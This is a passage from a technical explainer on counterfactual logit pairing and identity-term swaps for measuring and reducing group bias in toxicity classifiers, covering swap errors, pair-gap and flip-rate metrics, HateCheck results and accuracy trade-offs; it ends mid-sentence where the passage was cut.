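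Even a correct replacement may leave other words that point to the original group, as when "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church". In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) applied word-list swaps to non-toxic internet comments and found that this problem varies a lot between groups. They rated a swap as good if it was fluent, dropped all reference to the original group, kept the label and stayed reasonably close in meaning. Of 200 swaps in comments about Islam, 84.5% were good. In smaller samples of 20 comments per topic, the figure was 80% for Islam, 50% for Judaism, 50% for gay, lesbian and other non-straight orientations, and 35% for transgender people. Changing "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes", for example, leaves a comment about the same issue, because people rarely write "cisgender athletes"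 unless the subject is transgender athletes.

In ratings by Fryer and colleagues, deleting the identity terms left a fluent text in only 47% of the comments about Islam, compared with 96.5% for substitution. This is a reason to be cautious about the suggestion in TensorFlow's guide that deletion is usually enough. Deletion works for "the Muslim woman", where the term is an adjective, but a sentence whose subject is "Muslims" loses its subject. Fryer and colleagues suspect that classifiers built on large language models will be more sensitive to disfluent text than older ones.

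The harm from a bad swap depends on what it changes. "Black car" and "transgender car" are both harmless, so requiring equal scores teaches the classifier nothing false, although it wastes a training step on a phrase nobody writes. Requiring equal scores for "Jews go to church" and its original also teaches nothing false, but it doesn't address how the classifier treats the word "church". A swap that changes whether the comment is toxic is worse, because the penalty pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer.

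### Swapping several terms together

Garg and colleagues deferred comments that contain several references to a group to future work. Lohia replaces the identity terms one at a time and in every combination. For example, "She is going to church" yields "He is going to church", "She is going to temple" and "He is going to temple". If each of k terms has one replacement, there are 2^k − 1 swapped versions.

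To limit the number of swapped texts, Lohia uses a parser to separate independent clauses and combines replacements only within a clause. The sentence "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too" contains four identity terms and would have 15 swapped versions if replacements were combined across the whole sentence, but it has only six when the clauses are treated separately. A grammar checker and language models then filter out unrealistic results.

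Lohia measured the flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one swap changes the predicted label. On Wikipedia comments, it was 3.11% with single replacements and 4.38% with combinations. Some increase is unsurprising because the combinations include all the single replacements, and one flip is enough for a text to count.

Lohia added the swapped texts that had changed the classifier's prediction to its training data and retrained it, which is a form of counterfactual augmentation, not CLP. A fairer comparison uses single replacements to test both methods. On that test, the flip rate was 2.75% after training on single replacements and 2.4% after training on combinations. But for the combinations, Lohia also replaced some words that had driven the classifier's decision with their antonyms, as in "He is a polite white man" and "She is a rude black woman". This changes more than identity,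 so the improvement may not come from the combinations alone.

The word list has a similar problem. Lohia found many of the replacements by looking up antonyms in a thesaurus, which produced pairs such as "god" and "devil", "holy" and "unholy", and, under disability, "loser" and "winner". Changing "You are a loser" to "You are a winner" removes the insult, so the two sentences should not get the same score.

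### Four generators compared on Dutch posts

Grammar is a minor problem for single-word swaps in English, apart from slips such as "a Muslim" becoming "a Asian". But *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) warns that dictionary-based swaps tend to produce ungrammatical text, and the risk is greater in languages whose adjectives change form to agree with the noun. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Dutch.

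Researchers studying Dutch hate speech compiled 85 terms for nationality, skin colour, gender, sexuality, religion, age and ideology. Translating an English list would not have been enough, so they included "Moroccan", which names a large minority in the Netherlands, and left out "Sikh" as irrelevant to hate speech there. Most groups needed both a noun and an adjective, such as "Nederlander" and "Nederlands", but to keep the list simple they added only one form of each adjective and no plurals.

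Of 25,720 training posts from Dutch social media, 2,649 contained a listed term. Bauer and colleagues produced swapped versions of these in four ways:

- They asked a language model to find the group terms and replace them with others of its own choosing.
- They gave a language model the 85 terms and asked it to choose replacements from them.
- They tried every other term on the list and kept the versions that the language model GPT-2 rated at least as likely as the original.
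- They used dictionaries sorted by type of group and part of speech, so that a noun for a gender could only replace another noun for a gender.

They then further trained BERTje, a Dutch language model, on each set of swapped posts. This was counterfactual augmentation, so the results are not direct evidence about CLP, although a developer using CLP in Dutch would need the same kind of generator.

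The test used the 85 terms in 34 short templates, half toxic ("destroy [term]") and half non-toxic ("hug [term]"). The last two columns of the table show how much the predicted label depended on the term, and lower values mean more even treatment.

| Generator | Swapped posts | Example of an error | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Language model, free choice | 15,175 | A football club's "red, black and green" became "student, teacher and principal" | 0.011 | 0.26 |
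| Language model with list | 21,562 | "Iemand zwart maken" (to discredit someone) became "iemand wit maken" (to make someone white) | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Sentence likelihood | 49,104 | "Pitiful immigrant" became "pitiful Turkish" | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Dictionaries | 20,393 | "Speak Dutch" became "speak Latina" | 0.003 | 0.28 |

The likelihood method made grammatical errors that Bauer and colleagues had expected GPT-2 to prevent. It used the adjective "Turks" where Dutch needs the noun "Turk", and wrote "jong mensen" without the adjective ending that the plural noun requires. The dictionaries did better but failed on words such as "Chinees", which can be a noun or an adjective. The language models could repair some sentences by adding a word, such as writing "a black person" where a plain swap would give "a black". But with the list, the language model still produced "marokkaan broeders" instead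 of "marokkaanse broeders" (Moroccan brothers). Bauer and colleagues give examples but no error rates, so the study doesn't show which generator makes the fewest mistakes.

All four retrained models treated the groups almost identically in non-toxic sentences but less evenly than the baseline in toxic ones. Bauer and colleagues suggest that unrealistic swaps added noise. Another possible explanation is that the retrained models flagged less overall. On real posts, they correctly classified about 80% of offensive posts, down from 91%, and between 81% and 84% of appropriate ones, up from 72%. A model that flags readily will flag nearly every toxic template whichever group it names, so the mistakes that differ between groups will be on the non-toxic templates. If it flags less, those mistakes will shift to the toxic templates.

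### Checking a sample before training

Two checks require only counting. The first counts the training texts that contain each term. In the TensorFlow tutorial, there were too few comments about transgender people to apply CLP to that group. The second counts the swapped texts that are identical to their originals, since these pairs have a penalty of zero whatever the classifier does.

Other errors show up only when someone reads the pairs. It is best to draw a separate sample for each term, because a random sample of all pairs would consist mostly of the commonest terms, and to include comments with several terms. The questions that Fryer and colleagues put to their raters work well here:

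- Is the swapped text fluent and consistent?
- Does it still refer to the original group, openly or by implication?
- Should it get the same label as the original?
- How close is it to the original in meaning and format?

The question about the label matters most for CLP, and a pair that fails it should not go into training, whether a human rater or an automatic filter catches the failure. A developer can usually repair other failures by protecting a fixed phrase, dropping an ambiguous term from the list, or swapping "church" along with "Christians". If the same few words cause trouble in many ways, a language model can choose a replacement from the list to fit each sentence, as in the pipeline of Görge and colleagues, or rewrite the whole comment.

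Small samples can miss a fair number of errors. If 6% of the swaps for a term are bad, a sample of 50 will include none of them about one time in twenty.

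## Measuring how much a swap changes the score

Once the swapped texts are in order, a tester can score each one and compare it with its original. Garg and colleagues summarise the results in the pair gap. For a single text x it is

gap(x) = E |f(x) − f(x′)|

or the average absolute difference between its probability of toxicity and that of each swapped version. The gap for a dataset is the average of gap(x) over all texts that have at least one swapped version.

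The baseline of Garg and colleagues scores "Some people are gay" at 0.98. Suppose the list of terms allows three swaps: "straight" (0.02), "Jewish" (0.28) and "Muslim" (0.46). The differences are 0.96, 0.70 and 0.52, so the pair gap is 2.18 / 3 = 0.73. The table repeats the calculation with each of the other sentences as the original.

| Original sentence | Score | Differences from the other three | Pair gap |
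|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.96, 0.70, 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.96, 0.26, 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.52, 0.44, 0.18 | 0.38 |

The classifier has a gap of 0.51 on a dataset with one copy of each sentence. If the dataset had ten copies of the "gay" sentence and one of each of the others, the same classifier would have a gap of 0.66. A pair gap therefore depends on the texts as well as the classifier, and two gaps are comparable only if the texts and the list of terms are the same.

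### Averages, ranges and flipped decisions

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, sorted 22 published fairness measures by what they compare. The pair gap compares each swapped version with the original, which shows how the classifier would have treated a real comment if it had named another group. Other measures compare the versions with each other. The average difference over the six possible pairs of sentences in the table is 0.51, regardless of which sentence the commenter wrote.

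The pair gap, like the penalty, is an average, so a single swap that changes the score a lot can go unnoticed. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) therefore also reports the range, which is the highest score among the versions minus the lowest. Another of its measures averages the signed differences over texts for one replacement at a time, showing which replacements raise the score and which lower it. The pair gap cannot show this because it uses absolute values.

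All these measures use probabilities, but a site acts on decisions. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which one text scores above the threshold and the other below it. At a threshold of 0.5, the baseline flags only the "gay" sentence, so half of the 12 comparisons in the table flip. At 0.4 it also flags the "Muslim" sentence, and two thirds flip. At 0.99 it flags nothing, so the flip rate is zero even though the scores differ as much as before.

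Small differences in score can still flip many decisions if enough texts lie near the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues took 4,000 online comments and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. The gap between a comment's highest and lowest toxicity scores averaged only 0.10 to 0.12. But when they compared the pronoun version of each comment with a name version, 10% to 40% of the comments that the model flagged in at least one version were flagged in only one, depending on the threshold. This share excludes comments that the model flagged in neither version, so it is higher than the flip rate over all comments. It is therefore best to report the pair gap with flip rates at the thresholds that sites are likely to use.

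### Which texts to test on

Garg and colleagues measured the gap on real comments and on templates such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE". The real comments were in a private dataset from another internet forum, where identity terms were more common than in the Wikipedia comments used for training. Real comments show how people write about a group, but some make no sense after the swap. In a template, the tester can put all the toxicity in words other than the identity term, so every version deserves the same score.

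To reduce the number of senseless swaps, they measured the gap only on texts of at most ten tokens (words or punctuation marks). This makes the pairs more reliable, but the gap on short comments does not reliably predict the gap on long ones. An identity term is a large part of the evidence in a ten-word comment, while the other words in a long comment may outweigh it. A long comment may also name the group several times, which could increase the effect of a swap.

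They also measured toxic and non-toxic texts separately, because some comments are toxic only because of the group they name, and their swapped versions should get a lower score. The baseline's gap was 0.24 on toxic comments and 0.14 on non-toxic ones, but part of the larger figure reflects score changes that a good classifier should make. On the templates, where a swap should never change the score, the gap was 0.06 for toxic sentences and 0.18 for non-toxic ones. The toxic gap is probably smaller there because a clear insult pushes the score close to 1 whichever group the sentence names.

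Prabhakaran and colleagues found something similar with names. Swaps tended to change a comment's score less when its original score was higher (a correlation of −0.48). *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) therefore measures each term's effect on 33 template sentences that range in toxicity. An inoffensive term should leave all 33 scores unchanged, while a highly offensive one should raise them all. If a term raises the scores of only the harmless sentences, that probably indicates an undesirable bias. Averaging over all 33 sentences could hide this pattern.

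Templates can also mislead. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, put racial terms into templates and had language models classify the sentiment of the sentences. Most of the models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentences were about White people than when they were about other groups. The researchers doubt that this is real hostility. They suggest that the errors occur because phrases like "a White cartoonist" are unusual, since English text often leaves it unsaid that somebody is White, but they have not tested this explanation directly. The effect was much smaller in some newer models. The same problem could still arise with "straight" or "cisgender", which writers also tend to leave out.

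### Comparing the swap with a paraphrase

Swapping an identity term changes both the group a text mentions and its wording, and many models respond to changes in wording that have nothing to do with identity. To separate the two effects, a tester needs a control, an edit of similar size that keeps the meaning.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how much a control can change the apparent bias in a swap test. They gave an 8-billion-parameter language model 919 medical questions in which the patient's gender was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the model's answers. Having another language model reword one sentence in each question changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). In a 70-billion-parameter model, the swap changed 7.4% of the answers and the paraphrase 6.0%. That 1.4-point difference was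 significant (p = 0.04), but much smaller than the 7.4% measured without a control.

Each paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the swap does. When Yang and colleagues asked a model whether patients could manage their condition at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% altered 14%. They therefore matched the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase to the share changed by the swap in each text. In one description, the swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase only changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

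For each text x, with swapped version x′ and paraphrase x″, they calculate

D = d(x, x′) − d(x, x″)

where d measures how far the model's output moves. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average of D is above zero, which would mean that swaps move the output more than paraphrases do. For a toxicity classifier, d could simply be the absolute difference in probability. The average of D would then be the pair gap minus the corresponding gap for paraphrases.

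Yang and colleagues checked that the test can detect a known effect. When they asked the 8-billion-parameter model whether each patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the answers, far more than paraphrasing did. But when they applied the test to an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant. All five involved an expressive style with exclamations and words such as "really", not gender.

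A result like this does not prove that gender has no effect. The paraphrases may have changed the meaning slightly, which would make the control too demanding, and this part of the work used only 100 patient descriptions. A large change in score after a swap also still violates counterfactual fairness, even if a paraphrase would have changed the score just as much. The control is more useful for choosing a remedy. If a model's score shifts with every change in wording, the model probably needs training on paraphrases as well as CLP, because CLP penalises only the shifts caused by changing identity terms.

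### Why flip rates miss real effects

Suppose a swap lowers a comment's score from 0.95 to 0.85. At a threshold of 0.5 the decision stays the same, so the flip rate counts the pair as unchanged. A measure that compares the two probabilities does detect the shift. Yang and colleagues simulated swaps of known strength to see how much this difference matters. In a typical case, measures that compared the probabilities text by text detected moderate effects almost every time, while flip rates detected them in hardly more than 5% of cases, the false alarm rate expected with no effect.

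Their study of occupations shows the same thing with real data. They asked two language models whether the subject of a short biography was a professor or a nurse, and then swapped the gender in the text. To measure the direction of the effect, they fitted

Δ = βs + error

where Δ is the change in the log-odds of "professor", and s is +1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for the reverse. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, so making the subject female reduced the odds of "professor" by about 40%. The effect was far too consistent to be chance, and it held up against the paraphrase control.

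Yet in the larger model, gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The log-odds typically lay 15 to 20 units from their average, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. For the smaller model, on a set of 1,724 biographies, the difference in flip rates was no longer significant (p = 0.09), while the text-by-text measures still detected the effect easily. For a developer looking for bias, comparing scores is therefore more useful than comparing flip rates. The flip rate is still useful for judging the consequences, which were small in this task.

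Unlike the convolutional networks of Garg and colleagues, many language models can give different answers to the same text. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran six models ten times each on 16 invented medical cases without changing a word. Two runs of the same case disagreed about a decision between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time, depending on the model. Such disagreements produce flips even if the model ignores identity completely.

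Bellibatlu and colleagues also worked out how much a real effect adds. Suppose a model flags a comment with probability p when it names one group and q when it names another. With one run of each version, the chance that the two decisions differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

The expression in square brackets adds the chances that two runs of the same version disagree. The swap's effect enters only as the squared difference, (p − q)². With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the versions differ 38% of the time, but 37 of those 38 percentage points come from random variation between runs. A tester who looked only at the flip rate would probably miss that the model flags one group's comments 50% more often than the other's.

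Counting the flips in each direction solves this. In the example, the model flags only the second version in 24% of pairs and only the first in 14%, and the difference equals the ten-point gap between p and q. However, this method can also miss effects, because those that point in opposite directions in different texts can cancel out.

### HateCheck and the models of 2026

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Isolating a term's effect requires sentences that differ only in that term. For *HateCheck*, a public test, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created sentences like this by filling in templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]" and "I love [IDENTITY]" for women, trans people, gay people, Black people,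 disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence, and Röttger and colleagues dropped the unclear ones. The test covers hate speech, which they define as abuse directed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. This is narrower than toxicity because it excludes ordinary personal insults.

A version of the language model BERT trained on tweets correctly classified 34.9% of the sentences about women but between 69% and 74% of the same sentences about each of the other groups. Jigsaw's Perspective service was right about 80% of the time for all seven groups. It was still unreliable despite this consistency, wrongly labelling 96% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful.

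*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models in September 2026 on the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 not. The models labeled each sentence following a short written instruction. They were not trained with CLP, so the results show how much a swap still affects current models, but not what the CLP penalty would achieve.

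All four models did well by the usual standard, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) of at least 0.95. But changing only the group still changed the classification in up to a tenth of the hateful templates.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses for women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
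| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 |

MiniMax had the lowest accuracy but treated the groups most evenly, so a developer could not have picked the most consistent model from the accuracy figures.

The last column uses a measure that Wang and Song call within-template excess error. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the model misclassifies template t when it names group g, and 0 if it gets it right. With seven groups and a set T of templates, the excess error for group g is

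Δ(g) = (1/|T|) Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) Σ_{h≠g} e(t, h) ]

For each template, this subtracts the average error for the other six groups from the error for g. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, the template adds 1 to the sum for women and −1/6 to the sum for each other group. If the model misses all seven versions, the template adds nothing to any of the sums, because the error is the same for every group. Over 325 hateful templates, an excess of 8.3 points means Hy4 missed about 27 more sentences about women than its average for the other groups.

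Unlike the pair gap, this measure needs labels and shows which group comes off worse. It also compares the groups on the same sentences, which the TPR and TNR gaps do not. Random errors that affect all groups equally tend to cancel out in this measure, but not in the share of verdicts that depend on the group. Wang and Song set the models' randomness setting to zero, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a model running on a provider's servers can still give inconsistent answers at that setting. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be noise. The excess for women in Hy4 and DeepSeek is too large and too one-sided to be noise, with 95% confidence intervals of 5.4 to 11.2 and 2.3 to 6.6 points.

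The models' explanations for their verdicts suggest what went wrong. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In 22 of the 30 templates that Wang and Song examined for this model, its explanations treated the sentence about women as personal or as not targeting a group, while citing protected status for another group. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general, so the more personal sound of "women like you" doesn't explain every miss. However, a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer.

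A definition should have helped if the models had misunderstood the task, so Wang and Song added HateCheck's own, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instruction. The excess fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition also raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It mentions national origin but not immigration status, and some of Hy4's explanations noted that immigrants were not listed.

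For non-hateful sentences, an apparent bias shrank when groups were compared on the same templates. On the full test, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the shared templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero. Eight of the 13 sentences about Black people that GLM wrongly flagged involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups.

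## Training with the penalty and choosing its weight

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional networks with and without the penalty and compared their pair gaps to find out how far it can reduce the effect of a swap. They split the 160,000 Wikipedia comments at random into training and development sets, and kept the version of each network that did best on the development set. They trained each kind of model ten times and report the averages. All models used the same settings except for λ. They measured the pair gap for the 35 training terms on the private forum's comments and on templates, and for the 15 held-out terms on the forum's comments.

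| Model | Forum comments, training terms | Forum comments, held-out terms | Non-toxic templates | Toxic templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.180 | 0.061 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.022 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.024 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

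The forum columns cover only non-toxic comments. On these, a weight of 0.05 halves the gap for the training terms, and a weight of 1 removes 95% of it. At a weight of 5, swapping one training term for another changes the probability by 0.2 percentage points on average. The gap on toxic comments also closes, which is a problem for comments like "That's so gay".

Augmentation did much worse. It narrowed the gap on forum comments by only 9% and widened it on non-toxic templates, from 0.180 to 0.226. Garg and colleagues don't explain the widening, but augmentation may have raised the scores of identity terms in general. A given change in the logit has the most effect on scores in the middle of the range, so a general rise would widen the gap on harmless sentences and narrow it on toxic ones, whose scores would move closer to 1. The gap on toxic templates did narrow, from 0.061 to 0.022.

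CLP reduced the gap for held-out terms only slightly, from 0.091 to 0.076 (about a sixth) at λ = 5, and the gap was larger at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.05. Garg and colleagues conclude that CLP generalizes to new terms better than blindness, which left the gap at 0.090. The averages support this, but the differences are small and the paper does not show how much the ten runs varied. A developer who wants equal treatment for a term should put it on the training list.

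### What the network learned

Garg and colleagues also compared the networks' word embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between two identity terms was 0.25 in the baseline and 0.87 after training with λ = 5. The trained network therefore represented the terms almost interchangeably before it combined them with the words around them.

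This may explain why the effect hardly extends to new terms. The penalty moves the embeddings of the words in the pairs, but it doesn't move the embedding of an unlisted word towards them. Moving the embeddings also leaves the network with little information for telling the groups apart in comments where the difference matters.

Blindness also merges the identity terms, but the merged term scored much higher than identity terms did under CLP. When Garg and colleagues gave the CLP network a single identity term and no other words, the average score was 0.12. The blind network's neutral token scored 0.54 on its own, enough to get a comment flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The same difference appears in the scores for "Some people are ..." when it is completed with each of five terms.

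| Model | "gay" | "straight" | "Jewish" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

CLP reduced the largest difference in score between any two of these sentences from 0.96 to 0.01, partly by raising scores that had been right, such as the one for "straight". The increase does not change any classifications at a threshold of 0.5, but a site that sends everything above 0.1 to a moderator would now review all five sentences. The held-out term "Christian" scored about the same as the others, but the average gap for held-out terms shows that this was not typical.

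### Does the penalty cost accuracy?

Garg and colleagues write that their methods do not harm the classifier's performance. Their evidence is that every model had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random non-toxic one.

However, they computed the AUC on the general Wikipedia test set, where most comparisons involve no identity term. Suppose 5% of toxic and 5% of non-toxic comments contain one. Then both comments contain a term in 0.25% of comparisons, and exactly one does in 9.5%. If CLP made the network ten percentage points worse at comparisons where both comments contain a term, the AUC would fall by 0.00025, too little to show in three decimal places. A loss of two points where only one does would lower it by another 0.0019. Together, these losses would be about as large as the range that Garg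 and colleagues report.

The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If CLP lowers the scores of many toxic comments without changing their order much, the AUC stays about the same, but a site with a fixed threshold misses more of them. On forum comments that named a group, Garg and colleagues found that networks with a smaller pair gap missed more toxic comments. Their AUC result therefore shows that CLP does little harm to a classifier's performance on comments in general, but it is much weaker evidence about comments that mention a group.

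Zeng and colleagues, four students at Carleton College, repeated the experiment and found a larger drop in performance. As in the original paper, they trained convolutional networks on the Wikipedia comments, but they had to choose many details themselves because the paper omits them. They replaced the private forum data with Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites. The table shows their pair gaps on non-toxic comments.

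| Model | Training terms | Held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.064 | 0.175 |
| Augmentation, one copy per comment | 0.056 | 0.161 |
| Augmentation, all possible copies | 0.024 | 0.126 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.141 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

The penalty again narrowed the gap. At λ = 5 it removed 69% of the gap for the training terms, compared with 99% in the original, and 80% for the held-out terms, compared with a sixth in the original. However, Zeng and colleagues report that the network with a high λ got its small gap trivially, by classifying most comments as non-toxic. About 31% of the comments with training terms were toxic. A network that gives nearly everything a low score has a small gap for every term, including terms that never appeared in a training pair, so the improvement on held-out terms is probably part of the same failure.

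Zeng and colleagues blame the difference between the Wikipedia comments and Civil Comments. That can only be part of the explanation, because Garg and colleagues also trained on Wikipedia and tested on another forum. Still, the replication shows that a weight that works well on one dataset can ruin a classifier on another, and that measuring only the pair gap will not reveal the damage.

Augmentation did better in the replication. With all possible copies of each comment, it outperformed CLP with λ = 1 on the training terms, and it narrowed the gap on non-toxic templates instead of widening it. But the augmented network gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.99 and "Some people are straight" 0.02, almost exactly the baseline's scores. This is hard to explain, because adding every swapped version should have removed most of the link between "gay" and toxicity. It is a reason not to rely too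 heavily on the augmentation results.

### Results with transformers

Most text classifiers are now transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *fairBERTs* (2024) tests CLP on two transformers, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, using the Civil Comments dataset and swapping only gender terms.

| Model | Accuracy | Decisions unchanged by a gender swap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.3% | 84.8% |
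| BERT with CLP | 89.1% | 98.9% |
| BERT with gender terms masked | 89.1% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 92.0% | 81.1% |
| RoBERTa with CLP | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| RoBERTa with gender terms masked | 89.4% | 100% |

CLP nearly eliminated the flipped decisions but lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points for BERT and 1.8 for RoBERTa. Masking, another name for blindness, reduced it by about the same amount or slightly more. The paper suggests that the penalty limits the network's ability to capture the meaning of a comment. Another possibility is that gender terms helped the networks predict the raters' labels. If the raters were more likely to call a comment toxic when it mentioned women, a fairer classifier would match their labels less often, and its measured accuracy would fall.

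On restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, BERT's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones stayed at about 99% with CLP. But the penalty had almost nothing to correct, because the ordinary model already gave the same prediction after 99.4% of gender swaps.

*Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* also applies CLP to BERT. It measures performance by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts flagged. On posts from Gab, a far-right social network, the score was 73.3 without CLP and 70.0 when the researchers paired each non-hateful post with all its swapped versions. It fell to 62.1 when they swapped terms only within a category, such as one race for another. On posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, the score was 78.5 without CLP, 77.6 with all swapped versions, and 80.3 with swaps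 only within a category. CLP's effect on the F1 score therefore varies widely with the data and the choice of pairs, and is sometimes positive.

More recent work has tested augmentation on transformer classifiers. Bauer and colleagues used it for their Dutch classifiers. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), it lowered BERT's accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points in three tests.

Researchers have since applied the pairing penalty to language models that write answers. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, researchers at Meta trained a four-billion-parameter model to write answers that score highly under a reward model, using pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. The method closest to CLP penalizes the difference between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, with a weight of 0.1.

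Ordinary training made the answers better, but it also made the model's yes-or-no decisions depend more on the person's race or gender. The pairing penalty and the three other methods in the paper slowed this increase but did not stop it. The next-word penalty did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but worse on free text, where two answers would start out alike and then diverge. A toxicity classifier avoids this problem because it produces only one number per comment.

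### Google's library

Developers can apply CLP in Google's TensorFlow without writing the penalty themselves. TensorFlow's tutorial starts with a convolutional network already trained on Civil Comments. A helper function copies each comment that contains a listed term and deletes the term from the copy. The developer then wraps the network in CounterfactualModel, chooses a loss and a weight for the pairs, and trains for one more pass through the data. After training, the developer removes the wrapper, and the network can score new comments without altered copies.

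Besides using deletion, the tutorial's method differs from the published one in how it computes the penalty. According to TensorFlow's reference page, the library computes the penalty from the model's predictions. The tutorial's network ends with a sigmoid, so its predictions are probabilities, and the default loss squares the difference between them. For scores of 0.98 and 0.02, the gradient of this penalty on each logit is 0.04, about 400 times smaller than with squared logit differences. At the default weight of 1.0, this gradient never exceeds 0.3, whereas the penalty of Garg and colleagues has a gradient of 1 at λ = 1 for any pair of scores that differ. To reproduce their method, a developer has to remove the final sigmoid, use a training loss that accepts logits, and select the absolute difference, which TensorFlow's *Module* page lists among the alternatives.

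The tutorial reports flip rates of 13% for comments about women and 14% for comments about men before the extra training, and a fall of about 90% afterward. These figures are doubtful. In the code for the first measurement, the setting for the predictions on the altered comments is filled with the column of raters' toxicity labels instead. The "flip rate" may therefore be the share of comments on which the network disagreed with the raters. The overall rate of 8% fits this reading, since the network's error rate in the training log is about 7%. The code for the second measurement omits the setting, so the two results may not be comparable. The tutorial also says the number of flips fell by "over 35%", which does not fit well with a 90% fall in the rate.

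The library is no longer under development. Radharapu announced the CLP feature in April 2023, but piwheels' *tensorflow-model-remediation* dates the last release to May 2022, and Ecosyste.ms' *TensorFlow Model Remediation* shows that Google last changed the code in March 2023 and has since archived it. Developers can still install the package, but they may not need it, because the penalty takes only a few lines of code in any modern framework. The code scores both texts, averages the absolute difference between their logits, multiplies it by λ and adds the result to the loss.

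### Choosing λ

No single value of λ suits every project. Garg and colleagues got a gap near zero with λ = 1, while *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* tried several values on its two datasets, found that larger ones lowered accuracy, and used 0.2 for every method of generating pairs. Because its formula adds up the differences over all swapped versions, methods that produce more versions got a heavier penalty, which may account for some of the differences in F1.

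The same method can need different weights on different datasets. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) pairs each customer with a counterfactual version and penalises the difference in price between the two. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation and plotted the average prediction loss and the average price difference against the logarithm of the penalty weight, λ. They chose the value that kept both low, which was λ = 1 for one dataset and λ = 5 for the other.

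Reading a balance point off a graph leaves a lot to judgement, and it is tempting to choose whichever value makes the results look best. Setting limits in advance avoids this. TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation* advises developers to count the flips first and consider how much harm they do, which will show whether CLP is worth using at all. If it is, the following procedure works for a toxicity classifier:

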